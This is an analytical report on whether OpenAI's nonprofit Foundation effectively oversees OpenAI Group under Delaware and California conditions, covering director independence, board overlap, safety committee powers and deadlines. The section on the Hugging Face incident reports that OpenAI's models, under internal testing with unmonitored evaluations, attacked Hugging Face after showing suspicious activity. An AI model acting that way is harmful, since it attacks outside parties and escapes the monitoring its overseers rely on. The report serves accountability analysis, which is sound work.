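Part-time directors can't supervise a company with thousands of employees without help. Under a Support and Services Agreement, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably requires for its mission. These include access to OpenAI Group's advanced research, intellectual property, AI models and employees. Access to research and intellectual property must preserve their value.

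The agreement's terms favor the Foundation. If the Foundation and OpenAI Group disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI Group also cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

There is little sign that the Foundation has used these rights to supervise the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of employees dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group and rated this condition "potentially noncompliant". However, the agreement is not public, and OpenAI Group's duty depends on what the Foundation needs. If the Foundation never asked for staff to support the committee, the Foundation is mainly responsible for the failure.

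At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and he indicated that it did not. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain accepts that the Foundation's job is not to do safety research itself, but objects that Taylor left out its duty to oversee safety. His wording is weak evidence by itself, since he was answering a question about research, but it is consistent with the lack of oversight staff.

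### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nine months after the conditions took effect. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. The committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models internally, but the committee's oversight of development and its approval right might have prevented it.

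OpenAI staff noticed suspicious activity by the models before the attack but did not stop the tests, and the company's monitoring system did not cover the evaluations involved. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* report that two employees had told top executives months earlier that monitoring during tests was inadequate. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

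If this account is accurate, the executives put a release schedule ahead of a safety concern. The mission-only rule should prevent that kind of choice, but it applies to directors, and most decisions about testing never reach a board. Altman is both chief executive and a director, but the report as Marcus reproduced it does not name the executives. To show a breach, an attorney general would probably need evidence that directors knew of the problem and gave weight to something other than the mission.

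OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation into the incident, but nothing public shows whether the committee knew of the earlier problems or had any say in the decision to continue testing. Not For Private Gain rated compliance with the mission-only rule as "potentially noncompliant". The evidence does not support a much stronger rating, because a serious accident does not show what the directors considered.

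OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concentrates on technical causes, namely misaligned behavior in training and gaps in the safeguards for internal evaluations. The company paused some training and evaluation work in August until it could meet stricter security requirements. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The pauses suggest that OpenAI will accept delays for safety, at least after a public failure, but it is not known whether the committee required them.

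Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who concentrate on the models' behavior risk building OpenAI's defense for it. They want inquiries to examine management's decisions. Delaware's conditions call for the same focus, since they regulate what the people in charge may consider.

California has gone further than Delaware in public. By mid-November Bonta had followed his subpoena with a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A court could find the safeguards inadequate without deciding whether OpenAI Group's directors had considered only the mission. But the lawsuit, like Delaware's subpoena, could bring out emails, board minutes and committee papers that help answer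 that question.

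## Who sits on the two boards, and what fell due by October 2026

Delaware's conditions also require most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent of its management, and at least two of the Foundation's directors to stay off OpenAI Group's board. A director who is independent of management can still sit on both boards.

### Independence and separation

Under paragraph 13 of Delaware's Statement and paragraph 15 of the California Department of Justice's memorandum, an independent director of OpenAI Group cannot be an employee or a member of management, and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". OpenAI Group must also have three committees made up solely of independent directors: audit and risk, compensation, and nominations and governance. Altman, as chief executive, cannot join any of them.

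Under the separation rule, the Foundation director who chairs the Safety and Security Committee may not also be a director of OpenAI Group. The Foundation had a year from the recapitalization to have a second director who was not on OpenAI Group's board.

OpenAI says Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, is independent. But as a director of OpenAI Group, he shares responsibility for the decisions that the Foundation is supposed to check, and he owes duties to the company's stockholders. California's text does not require directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board to be independent, so Altman could help satisfy the separation rule by resigning from OpenAI Group's board, even if he stayed on as its chief executive.

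The table lists the Foundation's eleven directors, with the commercial ties that Not For Private Gain and *OpenAI Report Card* cite.

| Director | Boards | Ties that critics cite |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Both | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Both | OpenAI's chief executive; owns stakes in several of its partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Both | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer; owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras |
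| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Both, since July 2026 | Runs the digital bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Both, since July 2026 | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Both | None |
| Zico Kolter | Foundation only | None |
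| Paul Christiano | Foundation only, since September 2026 | None; he joined after Not For Private Gain drew up its list |

### Who decides that a director is independent

OpenAI Group's own board decides which of its members are independent. Not For Private Gain worried in November 2025 that the board would adopt "an unduly narrow reading" of the standard, and rated this condition "potentially noncompliant" in September 2026. It accepts that OpenAI Group meets the condition if independence only means not working for OpenAI, since Altman is the only employee or manager on the board.

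OpenAI Group's board has nine members, so at least five must be independent. If a stricter reading disqualified every director with a tie listed in the table, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would count as independent. The board would then be two short of an independent majority, and those three would have to fill all three committees.

Some of these ties look more serious than others. BNY is a large bank with many suppliers, so Vince probably has little personal stake in OpenAI's success. Sierra builds its product with OpenAI's models, which gives Taylor a business reason to care about their price and release dates. D'Angelo's position is more awkward. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California, and D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all hold shares in the chipmaker.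 The test is whether an interest "could" compromise a director's judgment, and D'Angelo's shares very likely could, even if he took no part in the decision to sign the contract.

OpenAI's website lists every Foundation director at closing except Altman as independent, but doesn't explain how OpenAI assessed their other businesses. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, quoted Taylor as saying that the experience of Vélez and Vince would matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world". His comment explains why OpenAI wanted them, but not why the head of a customer counts as independent. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to publish its standard for independence, the names of the directors who meet it and the membership of the three committees. As of September, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that the committees existed.

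Altman's investments have attracted more official attention. *OpenAI Report Card* puts his stakes at more than $2 billion across roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine his dealings before the IPO. His investments are relevant to the commitment in paragraph 14 of Delaware's Statement to have robust conflict-of-interest policies. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of those policies. The investments don't change the count of independent directors, because Altman was never one of them.

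The independence condition may matter more after an IPO. US stock exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt companies where a single holder has more than half the votes for the board. Since the Foundation appoints every director, OpenAI Group could probably claim this exemption. The agreements with Delaware and California would then be the main source of the requirement for an independent majority.

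### How the boards grew from 2025 to 2026

At closing, the Foundation had eight directors. Seven also joined OpenAI Group's board, while Kolter, the committee's chair, served only on the Foundation's. In July 2026 Vélez and Vince joined both boards, so nine of the Foundation's ten directors then sat on both.

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the Safety and Security Committee. According to the Foundation's notice, he is only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, although Axios reported that he had been appointed to both boards. The Foundation still had eleven directors when *OpenAI Report Card* came out in October, and there is no public sign of a later change.

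From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment was a public-relations move during the uproar over the Hugging Face attack. The timing fits, but he would be an odd choice if the only aim was reassurance. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also said that he was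 neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Kolter and Christiano both observe OpenAI Group's board, but Kolter's access has firmer legal backing. As the committee's chair, he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The company must give him everything it regularly shares with its directors, and anything else they get on safety and security. Under both the Delaware Department of Justice's summary and California's text, only the chair has these rights. Christiano's seat is based on OpenAI's own announcements, so the company could probably limit what he sees without breaking either agreement.

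### Did Christiano's appointment meet the one-year condition?

The deadline was 28 October 2026, seven weeks after Christiano joined. Whether his appointment counts depends on the wording.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not serve on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter and Christiano satisfy this requirement.

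It is less clear whether OpenAI met California's paragraph 14, which requires at least one "current NFP director", besides the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025. If "current" means in office at that time, one of the seven original dual directors had to leave OpenAI Group's board, and none did. OpenAI seems to have understood "current" this way, because its website said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board.

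OpenAI could reply that "current" means in office at the deadline, but that would make the word redundant, so the text better supports the stricter reading. The practical case for the stricter reading is weaker. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain urged the Foundation to appoint a new director with relevant expertise, because it had not chosen its existing directors with their new oversight role in mind. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise harsh about the board, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. Neither attorney general is known to have disputed this.

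Paragraph 12 of the Statement is the operative text for Delaware, not the press summary. Not For Private Gain treats paragraph 12 as the counterpart of California's paragraph 14 and paraphrases the two together, without the word "current". If paragraph 12 contains that word, OpenAI could still cite Jennings's own summary as evidence that her office wanted a certain number of nonprofit-only directors, whoever they were, and Delaware would have a hard time arguing that OpenAI missed the deadline.

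### Does the Foundation's board oversee itself?

Critics' main objection to the boards concerns their overlap. The argument runs as follows:

1. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through decisions of the Foundation's board.
2. Nine of the eleven people on that board are also directors of OpenAI Group.
3. Therefore, most of the people who would decide whether to overrule or dismiss the company's directors are those same directors.

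The table shows how much the two nonprofit-only directors can do alone, assuming that every director votes and a simple majority decides.

| Foundation's board | Directors | Nonprofit-only | Votes needed | Dual directors whose support the nonprofit-only directors need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At closing, October 2025 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| After the July 2026 appointments | 10 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| After Christiano joined | 11 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
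| If an original dual director had also left OpenAI Group's board | 11 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

At closing, Kolter needed four dual directors to agree with him to pass a resolution, and he and Christiano together still need four. Christiano's appointment only offset the two dual directors added in July. Six of the nine dual directors can pass any resolution without either of the nonprofit-only directors. Recusal would not help much, because if all the dual directors stepped aside, only two people would be left to decide.

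The Foundation's powers still have some use despite the overlap. Four dual directors might well join Kolter and Christiano in dismissing one colleague for bad behavior. They are much less likely to reverse a decision that OpenAI Group's whole board had just made, since they would be overruling themselves. The Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release without a vote of the full board, but only its chair must be a nonprofit-only director, so its other members may have the same conflict.

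OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. Parent companies often share directors with wholly owned subsidiaries, which causes few problems because their interests are the same. But OpenAI Group has outside investors, whose interests may conflict with the mission.

Directors who sit on both boards owe separate legal duties to each body. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) that sitting on two boards does not dilute the loyalty a director owes to either. The mission-only rule should make the two duties coincide on safety and security. The duties can differ on other questions, such as the terms of an IPO, where a dual director must also weigh stockholders' interests. Even with these duties, a director who has approved a launch date at OpenAI Group will find it awkward to object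 to it at the Foundation.

Directors who sit on both boards must take a yearly course on the duties they owe each one, under paragraph 21 of California's memorandum and the matching paragraph 19 in Delaware. Outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer teach the course, so an officer of the company helps to instruct the people who supervise it. The training can make directors notice a conflict of interest, but it doesn't add votes from directors who have none. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers and has called for an independent chief executive. The Foundation had no chief executive in September 2026. Having its own lawyers or an independent chief executive would probably do more for the board's independence than a yearly course, because the directors would get regular advice from people who don't work for the company.

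The observer rights give Kolter information but no vote. The Attorney General's power to sue is a stronger safeguard, since she can act when the Foundation's board does not want to. But she first has to learn that something is wrong, and most of the recurring duties in the agreements are meant to inform her or the public.

### The timetable and the first annual report

The table shows the duties with a date or a regular interval, with their paragraph numbers in Delaware's Statement.

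| Duty | When | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Second nonprofit-only director (¶12) | By 28 October 2026 | Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 |
| Public report on OpenAI Group's progress toward the mission (¶15) | At least once a year | No sign of a first report |
| Senior members of OpenAI Group available to meet the Attorney General (¶16) | Quarterly, or more often if needed | Nothing public |
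| Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee available to meet the Attorney General (¶16) | Twice a year | Nothing public |
| Notice of changes to control, the company's mission or the Class N rights (¶17) | 21 days before the Foundation consents | No known event that required notice |
| Training for dual directors (¶19) | Once a year | Nothing public |

California's text requires OpenAI's people only to "be available" for meetings, so OpenAI would not have broken the condition if an attorney general's office did not ask for a meeting in some quarter. Neither the meeting duty nor the training duty requires OpenAI to publish anything, so the lack of public information about them is unsurprising.

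The annual report is different because OpenAI Group must make it fully public. Not For Private Gain had found no report by early September 2026. In early November, the latest entries on OpenAI's *Recent news* and *Global Affairs* pages did not include one either. OpenAI may have published it somewhere less prominent, but a report meant for the public should not be hard to find.

If no report exists, OpenAI Group is probably late. "At least annually" most naturally means that the first report was due within a year of the recapitalization, by 28 October 2026. But California's text sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that a report covering the first full year can only come after that year ends, or that one report per calendar year is enough. The second argument would hold only until 31 December. Either attorney general could settle the question by asking for a date.

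The agreements also specify little about what the report must contain. It has to "demonstrate" progress toward the mission, which OpenAI Group might try to do with a list of products and user numbers. Without the condition, OpenAI Group would owe only a statement to its stockholders every two years. Not For Private Gain wants the report to describe cases in which directors' two loyalties conflicted and what the directors decided. It also wants figures for the money and staff supporting the Safety and Security Committee, so that outsiders can compare them from year to year. OpenAI could arguably comply without including any of this.

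### The watchdogs' scorecards and OpenAI's account

Not For Private Gain's September review covers 18 commitments OpenAI made to Delaware. Besides the three it marked as potentially noncompliant, it rated four compliant, seven "presumed compliant," one partially met and one uncertain. The remaining two, the second nonprofit-only director and the annual report, were not yet due. Because the largest group is only presumed compliant, the review is stronger evidence of OpenAI's limited disclosure than of its compliance.

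A month later, with Christiano on the board, *OpenAI Report Card* judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It said his appointment came "at the last minute", which is unfair because he was appointed seven weeks early. Its complaint that two out of eleven is a small number is more persuasive.

OpenAI's statements describe the formal structure accurately. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit", and according to both scorecards it has the powers the agreements require. When it appointed Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation said that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The critics would agree, but they object that such people still have only two votes.

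The accounts conflict most directly over how many directors are independent. If OpenAI considers Vélez and Vince independent, as it did the other outside directors, it counts eight of OpenAI Group's nine directors as independent. Critics count three on their strictest reading.
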